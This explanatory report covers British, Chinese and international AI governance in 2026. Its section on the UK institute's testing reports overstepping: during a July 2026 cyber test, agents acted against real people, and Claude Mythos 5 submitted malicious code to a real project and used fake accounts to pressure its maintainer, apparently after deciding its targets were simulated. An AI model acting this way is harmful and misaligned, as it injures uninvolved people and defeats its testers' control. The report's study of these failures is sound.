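### Money, staff and the Alignment Project

In 2023 the government promised to keep funding the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided it still needed the money. That promise remained in place after the government changed and the institute was renamed. The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

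In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, nearly two years' worth of that budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money was part of a £415 million security package that also included £165 million for defence against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for AI cyber defences. More than two-thirds of the package therefore went to projects that closely fit the security framing, and the rest went to the institute, which studies both attackers and the models.

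The institute's senior staff also came from both intelligence and AI research. Adam Beaumont, an interim director after the renaming, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) in that role.

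The Alignment Project is the best evidence that loss of control remained a priority. The institute launched it on 30 July 2025, five and a half months after the renaming, with more than £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charitable funders. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Private investors would fund companies working on alignment. In February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 projects.

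Irving said at the launch that highly capable misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". Kyle said alignment was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one". But in February he had given chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud as examples of what the team had always focused on. The founding paper supports both descriptions, and Kyle apparently chose between them to suit the occasion.

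The project pays for research into how models behave when nobody is misusing them. A government that had narrowed its interest to criminals and hostile states would have had little reason to set it up. Its £15 million in funding is small, however, compared with the institute's annual budget, and tiny compared with what companies spend on building models.

### Testing after the renaming

The institute continued to publish on both kinds of danger. Every page of its website has a link at the top to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In October 2026 its homepage also featured a comparison of models' hacking skills, in which the best openly available models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The homepage also featured a large study in the journal *Science* of how chatbots persuade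 people, a subject the institute had first classed under effects on society. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026, describes the institute's methods for alignment testing and a trial of them on four frontier models.

In July 2026 the institute had an accident while testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), it had given the models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to find out the most that a model could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

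In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm and has since tightened its security and monitoring. *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (MLex, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also went beyond the test. The institute called the episode a sign of "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm could come from agents exceeding their authority as well as from people misusing them.

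In October the AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which examines how alignment failures had contributed to the incident and what evaluators could learn from them. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation, watched what models did, and asked them directly what the task allowed.

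Mythos 5 often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

A model that concluded the people were simulated was correct in the reruns, but the same kind of reasoning had appeared in July, when the people were real. The model's answers to direct questions also make an innocent mistake less likely, though its answers in one conversation are imperfect evidence of how it reasoned in another. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to think it is being tested.

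The study is also relevant to Khlaaf's worry about independence. Anthropic had helped fund the Alignment Project and was supplying models for testing, yet the institute published an unflattering account of Anthropic's model. One case does not prove that the institute is always so frank, and its access still depends on the companies' consent.

### The missing frontier AI bill

Before winning the July 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised to end that dependence with binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. At the beginning of December 2026, Britain still had no such law.

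In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an accident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy. Some belong to the frontier-risk framing, such as the lack of agreed risk thresholds and of any power to halt a model's deployment. Others belong to the product framing, such as weak liability and redress for people harmed by AI. The committee recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws and an international convention.

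The government had been divided for some time. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that it was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. That month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger safeguards and called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power", as Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

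By December ministers had decided to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to set common standards. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the BBC a second reason for waiting, that a purely British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

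Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. The companies with the most advanced models are mostly American or Chinese, and one of them might release a model late in Britain, or not at all, to avoid a demanding law. The institute could also lose some of the access that companies now give it voluntarily. But he overstated the case, since the European Union and California have both passed laws on frontier models. The EU does have a much larger market than Britain, and California has the developers' headquarters. Britain's weaker position is more a reason to choose modest rules, such as a duty to report accidents, than to have none.

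Britain's first compulsory powers over frontier developers may come from a cybersecurity law. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary, Smith (2026) reports that in October the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill had not yet become law when Smith wrote. If Parliament passes the clause, the government will have used the security framing to obtain something close to what the frontier-risk framing had led people to expect in 2023.

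### The prime minister's warning and the international network

In late November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the risks. The institute reported that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It stressed its uncertainty but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

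Burnham took up the warning before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, with the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems, and set up a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Kyle's letter had raised loss of control in its last paragraph. The other three guardrails concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI useful and away from criminals.

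Other countries soon set up institutes like Britain's, and governments agreed at the Seoul summit to link them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Within seven months, Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, while Canada kept it. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes methods that all the members share, so they did not have to choose between "safety" and "security".

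Burnham has since offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, and asked it to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Under its founding paper, the institute could inform rules but not write them. Drafting standards for other governments would give it more influence over regulation, but it would still have no legal power over any company.

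## China's rules for AI services and its statements on frontier risk

The British argument over replacing "safety" with "security" would be hard to hold in Chinese, because one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both. English translators have to choose between them. China's national standard for chatbots and similar services was given an English title beginning "Basic security requirements" by its Chinese authors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, titled its translation *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Its editors explain that they mostly use "safety" because they judged that the Chinese authors were chiefly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems and had less to say about deliberate abuse or sabotage.

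TC260, the committee that proposed and administers the standard, has also published guidelines on AI risks under the English title "AI Safety Governance Framework". Both documents use the same word, *anquan*, in their Chinese titles, but the English titles could suggest that the committee treats chatbots as a security matter and AI in general as a safety matter.

CSET's choice also has a problem, because the first item on the standard's list of content that a chatbot should not produce is incitement to overthrow the state, which few English speakers would call a safety problem. The word "safety" or "security" in a translated Chinese document is therefore poor evidence of how officials framed the issue, and the duties attached to the word are better evidence.

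### From recommendation algorithms to generative AI

China regulates AI mainly at the point where a company offers it to the public. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the internet. Its first AI rules covered feeds and search results. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, begins with the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022 and apply to services such as short-video apps, search engines and online shops. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and may not use data on a customer's habits to charge them an unreasonably different price.

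A provider must also file its algorithm with the regulator and carry out a security assessment if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". These are services through which many people could form an opinion or start to act together. The later rules on synthetic media and generative AI use the same phrase to define who has to file.

Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software-generated text, sound, images and virtual characters, followed in January 2023. They concern the authenticity of content and extend the filing duty from companies that run such services to companies that supply the technology. China therefore had a filing system for generated content about six weeks after ChatGPT came out, when most other governments were only beginning to discuss the subject.

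### The 2023 Interim Measures

Seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August, eleven weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including companies that sell access through an API. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

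Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This matters for frontier risk because a Chinese laboratory could train a model of any size, discover that it writes working cyberattacks, and keep using it in-house without having to report to the CAC under these measures. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, covered large training runs even if the company never released the model. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 during in-house testing, the kind of work the Chinese exemption covers. Other Chinese laws, such as those on breaking into computers, would still apply to such an accident.

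Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that the law prohibits, such as calls to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Providers must take steps against discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms. They must also respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation, and make their services more transparent and accurate. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang read the measures as a response to the risks of public-facing services, particularly those from information content.

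Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, Chinese law treats the company as the source of the accusation, not just its host. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. It must also watch for people using the service for illegal activities, respond with measures such as a warning or cutting off access, keep the records and report the activity.

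These duties fit the product framing because the provider is responsible for what the system produces. Unlike Utah's rules on mental health chatbots or the EU's abandoned liability proposal, China's rules protect the state from harm as well as users and bystanders.

### Launching a chatbot, step by step

A company in China that wants to offer a text chatbot needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if the service could shape public opinion. It can prepare with GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard translated by CSET and in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But the standard is partly intended to support officials' work on filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

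Some of the numbers are requirements in the main text, and others come from an appendix of reference methods:

| What the company prepares or tests | Number | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in a data source | At most 5 percent | Main text |
| Keyword library for filtering | At least 10,000 entries | Reference appendix |
| Questions for testing the chatbot's answers | At least 2,000 | Reference appendix |
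| Answers free of all 31 listed risks | At least 90 percent | Main text |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | At least 500, with at least 95 percent refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | At least 500, with at most 5 percent refused | Reference appendix |

The company starts with its training data. It samples 1,000 pages from a discussion forum and finds banned content on 62 of them, or 6.2 percent, so it may not collect the forum at all. A news archive passes because only 1.3 percent of its sample is banned content. The company samples the archive again after collecting it, then filters everything it plans to train on. In the reference method, assessors check at least 4,000 items of the finished data by hand and expect 96 percent of them to be clean, so a sample of 4,000 can include up to 160 items with banned content.

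Next, the company writes test questions covering 31 risks. Eight are political or criminal content, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy, and two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services like medicine. Each of the political, criminal and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other fourteen needs at least 20. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company has to write another 870 questions, on any of the risks, to reach the required 2,000. It also has to update the questions every month.

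Testers then put at least 1,000 of the questions to the chatbot and judge the answers by hand. At least 90 percent of the answers must be clean, so a chatbot that gives 930 clean answers out of 1,000 passes. A second check with automatic tools must also reach 90 percent.

The chatbot does worse on the refusal test. It refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, but also 24 (8 percent) of the 300 it should answer, because the engineers told it to avoid politics. The list of acceptable questions has to include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot that refuses every question on these subjects will fail. After the engineers loosen the filter, the chatbot refuses 286 of the first set and 11 of the second, and passes both.

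Before launch, the company sets up a complaints channel, hires people to monitor the service, and explains the chatbot's limitations on its website. It gives users an easy way to opt out of having their conversations used in future training, for example within four clicks of the main screen. It then completes the security assessment and files the algorithm. The Interim Measures require a filing rather than a licence, but a company whose chatbot had failed the tests would probably have trouble with the filing. After launch, the company carries out a new in-house assessment whenever it makes an important update to the model.

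Officials would learn a good deal from the tests about what the chatbot says, but little about the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. The list of 31 risks does not name chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models that deceive their operators. A recipe for a nerve agent would presumably fall under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", but the company could write its 2,000 questions without asking for one. The pass mark also suits content moderation better than it suits these dangers, because failing one time in ten is a nuisance if the chatbot tells a rude joke but a serious danger if it gives out working weapons instructions.

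It is unclear how strictly officials apply these rules. CSET's editors doubted that the standard's tougher measures were enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. However, the law firm Bird & Bird reported in its *China TMT* that AI enforcement had intensified significantly by the end of 2025.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI are among the organisations that drafted the standard. By November 2025, MiniMax and 01.AI had helped write a detailed test for separatist content, which the regulator backed. They had not published the safety frameworks they had promised after the Seoul summit, a commitment the regulator did not back.

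### Labels on generated content

The Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and video. Since 1 September 2025, separate labelling rules have applied to text and audio as well. They provide for explicit labels, which people can see or hear, such as a line of text over a video. They also provide for implicit labels, which are hidden in the file's metadata and identify the service that made the file. Social media platforms must check for implicit labels and tell users when a post appears to be synthetic.

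Western campaigners had proposed watermarks on synthetic content in the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and China's rules made them compulsory. Guidance also became law fairly quickly. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had proposed standards for explicit and implicit labels one year before the rules took effect.

### Humanlike companions

The newest rules concern chatbots that behave like friends, relatives or lovers. The CAC published a draft at the end of December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance beyond its initial focus on content controls to include addiction and psychological harm. The CAC and four other bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

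China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI interactive services apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction (Article 2, in City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). They exclude customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants and educational or scientific services unless these involve such interaction. Carnegie had warned that the effect of the draft would depend on whether it covered only companion apps or nearly all chatbots. The exclusions mostly settle that question, but a general assistant that a lonely person talks to every night is still hard to classify.

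Providers may not generate content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They may not flatter users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. Replacing a user's social life may not be an aim of the service. The other main duties are more specific:

- After every two hours of continuous use, the service reminds the user of the time.
- When a user asks to leave, the service stops promptly and does not keep the conversation going to hold them back.
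- Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other humanlike service.
- If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider intervenes and contacts the user's guardian or emergency contact.

To carry out the last duty, a provider has to collect an emergency contact when someone registers and then monitor very intimate conversations for signs of crisis. The rules tell providers to protect privacy while they do this, but a person who confides in a chatbot because they do not want their family to know may reasonably say less.

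A company must submit a safety assessment to the provincial branch of the regulator before launching a companion service. It must submit another if new technology substantially changes the service, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds are based on the number of users, which makes sense if the danger grows with the audience. The American order of 2023 used the number of computing operations instead.

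The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for a serious violation and 200,000 yuan for one that has harmed someone's life or health. Both are far below California's maximum for frontier developers. A large Chinese company would fear the other penalties much more, since officials can order a service to close and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

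董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final text for loose definitions and for leaving unclear which companies it binds. They want separate duties for the company that runs a companion app and for those that only indirectly provide the service. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable people by age alone. Minors and the elderly get special protections, but a severely depressed 35-year-old does not, although he may be in more danger than a cheerful 70-year-old. They would also take a user's mental state into account, which would require providers to find out even more about their users.

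The companion rules come closer to the agent view than the Interim Measures do. An AI companion may learn to flatter people because flattery kept test users talking, even if nobody designed it to manipulate them, and the rules treat that behaviour as a hazard in itself. The duty still falls on the provider, as in any product rule. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators as shifting their attention from how algorithms perform to what happens when AI becomes a companion as well as a tool. It connects the companion rules with three other measures from the same few weeks: ethics reviews for AI research and development, standards for humanoid robots, and draft rules on digital virtual humans.

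### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China's statements on frontier risk are mostly outside its rules for AI services. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). China's ambassador to the United Nations then asked by letter for the text to be circulated as a General Assembly document (Zhang, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). China then endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, two weeks after Xi's announcement.

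The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains a few ideas that would have suited the Bletchley summit. It calls on developers to make sure that AI "always remains under human control", and on governments to promote a risk-based testing system and work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It mentions "unpredictable risks" but not catastrophe.

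Much of the rest is about who gets to develop AI. China says all countries should have equal rights to develop it, whatever their size or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China the day before Xi spoke. China also supports talks within the UN, where developing countries have many more votes than rich democracies, on an international institution to govern AI.

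### Loss of control in the two safety frameworks

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. Neither version is binding. In the first version, TC260 warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". This warning goes further in treating AI as an agent than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

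The warning comes last in the list of risks, though, under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and family. For ethical risks, TC260 proposed emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure, and data filtering to prevent discrimination. Emergency controls might help against a system that resists its operators, but TC260 did not propose testing models for any of the behaviour it had described.

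TC260 worried that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it could automatically find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets. This is so close to the definition of a dangerous model in Biden's 2023 order that the drafters had probably read it. TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, but it did not give a number. Neither the Interim Measures nor the current chatbot standard requires such registration.

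The second version came out on 15 September 2025. It adds a category for risks from society's large-scale use of AI, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework also introduces five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates.

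*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie analysis, found that TC260 discussed catastrophic risk in more depth than before. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator shut a system down at once. It also gave the most authoritative discussion so far of the risks of models whose weights anyone can download, including that criminals could train malicious versions. China's developers publish many such models. TC260 proposed strengthening assessments of how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

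Chinese commentators noticed the change too. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Sheehan and Singer quote, wrote that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations. The China Daily (2025) reported on a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" and said it was meant to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival. Wang's commentary is not government policy, but it appeared on the CAC's official website, so the regulator probably did not consider such concerns absurd.

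Like *anquan*, "loss of control" can mean different things. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary use it can mean that a machine stops working according to its rules, or that people can no longer manage it. The frameworks use it in several ways. One passage in the first version is about power grids or banks failing because of improper use or an outside attack. A passage in the second is about knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons getting out. Only some of the passages concern a model that acts against its operators' intentions, so counting how often the term appears would exaggerate Chinese attention to that danger.

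### New institutions at home and abroad

Around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese researchers presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It lacks the British institute's large public budget and has no testing staff of its own, but it gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to. Its name pairs safety with development, as the Chinese government's formula on AI does.

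In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan covers safety along with computing infrastructure, data, shared standards, energy use and help for developing countries. Its mix of subjects is closer to that of the Paris statement, which China had signed five months earlier, than to that of the Seoul ministers' text, which China had not signed. That September, China proposed an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" at the UN, which Sheehan and Singer described as a relatively vague call for other countries to follow China's example in spreading AI through their economies.

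### AI Plus, agents and the missing AI law

The domestic model for that proposal is "AI Plus", a policy that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It follows the innovation framing and gives the state a very active role. The government wants AI used in industry, science, education, health care and public administration, and set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the government research institute CAICT, compares the policy to a flywheel, in which innovation leads to use and use leads to more innovation. It argues that development can last only if safety is at the core of the flywheel. On this view, safety supports growth and rarely conflicts with it.

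China's goals for AI companions conflict. As 董 and 汪 point out, the State Council's AI Plus document calls for faster development of companion apps, whose addictive effects the CAC set out to limit eight months later. The CAC's rules contain both aims. Article 6 encourages humanlike services for looking after children and keeping old people company, and later articles restrict how providers may offer them.

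Agents raise a similar problem. The government has a target for their adoption, but IAPP, the international association of privacy professionals, notes that the Interim Measures and other early rules gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents. It counts agents among the subjects of China's newer rules, along with ethics and humanlike services. Under the chatbot standard, testers judge a model's answers to questions, which would reveal little about an agent that gives acceptable answers but deletes the wrong files.

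China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026, adding an article on AI. Under the article, the state is to support research, algorithms, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring. The article brings AI into a statute that ranks above the CAC's measures, but it gives frontier developers no specific new duties.

A general AI law looked likely for a while. The State Council planned in both 2023 and 2024 to send a draft to the legislature, but left it out of its 2025 plan. In April 2026, 解 and colleagues described a system that was basically complete without such a law, consisting of departmental rules for particular uses of AI on top of general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. This system lets the CAC write a rule on AI companions in a few months, but it also makes it easy for officials to regulate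 one service after another without deciding what to do about the most capable models themselves.

### Whether the frontier-risk language guides policy

There is a good case for reading the frontier-risk passages as diplomacy. TC260 wrote the first framework partly to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and both versions came with official English translations. Another China Daily report quotes an official of China's computer emergency centre on "deepening consensus" about AI safety and ethics. A government that sounds responsible about AI is in a better position to complain about export controls. China also gives up little by including the passages, since they do not oblige any company to test a model or delay a release.

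Sheehan and Singer considered this reading but concluded that the framework was mainly a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy. TC260 released the second framework during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. Chinese officials also use the frameworks. Four months after the first, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it, and ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

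Sheehan and Singer give strong evidence about who the framework is for, but weaker evidence about whether officials will act on loss of control, because the framework covers nearly thirty risks and officials can choose among them. Labelling is the clearest example so far of guidance becoming law, and it deals with the authenticity of content, which has concerned Chinese regulators since before ChatGPT. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the priority, and judge that China still gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They add that China's system for evaluating frontier risks is behind the American one.

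The chatbot standard supports the same conclusion, since none of its 31 risks concerns a model's efforts to escape control. China's market regulator and its national standards body issued it in April 2025, seven months after TC260 warned that AI might try to seize control from humans. However, the drafters based the standard on a technical document from February 2024, before the first framework existed, so the next revision will be better evidence.

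The Communist Party has its own reason to take the danger seriously because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. The party already requires chatbots to pass a test on separatism, so it would probably worry about a system that ignores orders altogether. The warnings are therefore unlikely to be meant only for foreigners, even if they have produced little so far.

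By 2026 China's arrangement was nearly the opposite of Britain's, with binding rules for chatbots but little more than guidance on models that act on their own. The grading standard could begin to change that. It would sort AI systems partly by intelligence, so regulators could place stricter duties on a very capable model even if it had few users.

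## The New Delhi summit, 2026, and the wording of four declarations compared

China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, which India held in New Delhi in February 2026. The three had not agreed on a summit text since Bletchley Park, because China signed nothing in Seoul and the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

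### What India wanted

India was the first Global South country to host one of these summits. At the opening, its electronics and information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted to "democratise [AI] technology, deploy it at scale, and make it accessible to all", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), Vaishnaw also stressed sovereignty and described five layers India was working on: applications, models, computing power, talent and energy.

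India wanted investment too. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years. The two largest pledges came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance, which promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, which promised $100 billion by 2035. Together these exceed $200 billion, but over a much longer period, so the minister was either relying on a good deal of other money or counting some of the pledged money early.

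In the same speech, Vaishnaw also called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and for putting human safety at the heart of AI, but the words "risks" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration.

### Seven areas of cooperation

The declaration has seven sections, one for each of the summit's pillars, which India called "Chakras". In each, the governments say why the subject matters, then acknowledge one or two voluntary projects. The full text is in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

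| Area | Voluntary project |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
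| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI, and an infrastructure playbook |

The governments "take note" of most of these projects, a phrase that commits them to very little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times in fewer than 900 words.

In the two-paragraph section on security, the governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures", and of technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation" while serving the public interest. They add that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better, but do not say what those aspects are. The phrase could cover stolen model weights, cyberattacks or a model that resists its operators, and no government has to act on any of them.

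Access gets much more attention. The governments call affordable connectivity a prerequisite for using AI, and they want every country to be able to develop and deploy it. They do not discuss who controls the supply. Nolan put the American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at roughly 90 percent. In Paris, governments had listed "avoiding market concentration" among their aims, but the New Delhi text has no equivalent. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, argued in his speech at the summit that every government and hospital running AI needs to control "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could otherwise withdraw the service.

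Nolan also credited the declaration with ensuring "ethical safeguards and transparency". The text contains none of those words, and it does not mention human rights, privacy, fairness or bias. All three earlier declarations mentioned human rights. People who had complained since 2023 that attention to frontier risk was crowding out present harms gained nothing in New Delhi, because governments dropped both subjects.

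### Who endorsed it, and when

The declaration is dated 19 February. Delegates expected it on Friday the 20th, but India published it late on Saturday the 21st, after the summit had ended. That evening India's public broadcaster reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The embassy lists 89 endorsers: 87 states, the European Union and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

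The embassy's list includes all the G7 countries, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. It omits Nigeria and Türkiye, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and South Africa, which signed in Paris, though the higher total may include one or two of these three.

### Why the United States and Britain could accept it

The American position had not softened since Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the delegation and recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that JD Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios also repeated that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, though he said some kind of regulatory framework was necessary at home.

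The text had changed a great deal, however, and most of what the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris was gone. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the United Nations, gender or diversity, and does not use the words "inclusive" or "governance". Its environmental content is mostly about energy efficiency, which also saves money. The governments promise to respect national sovereignty in one passage and national laws in another.

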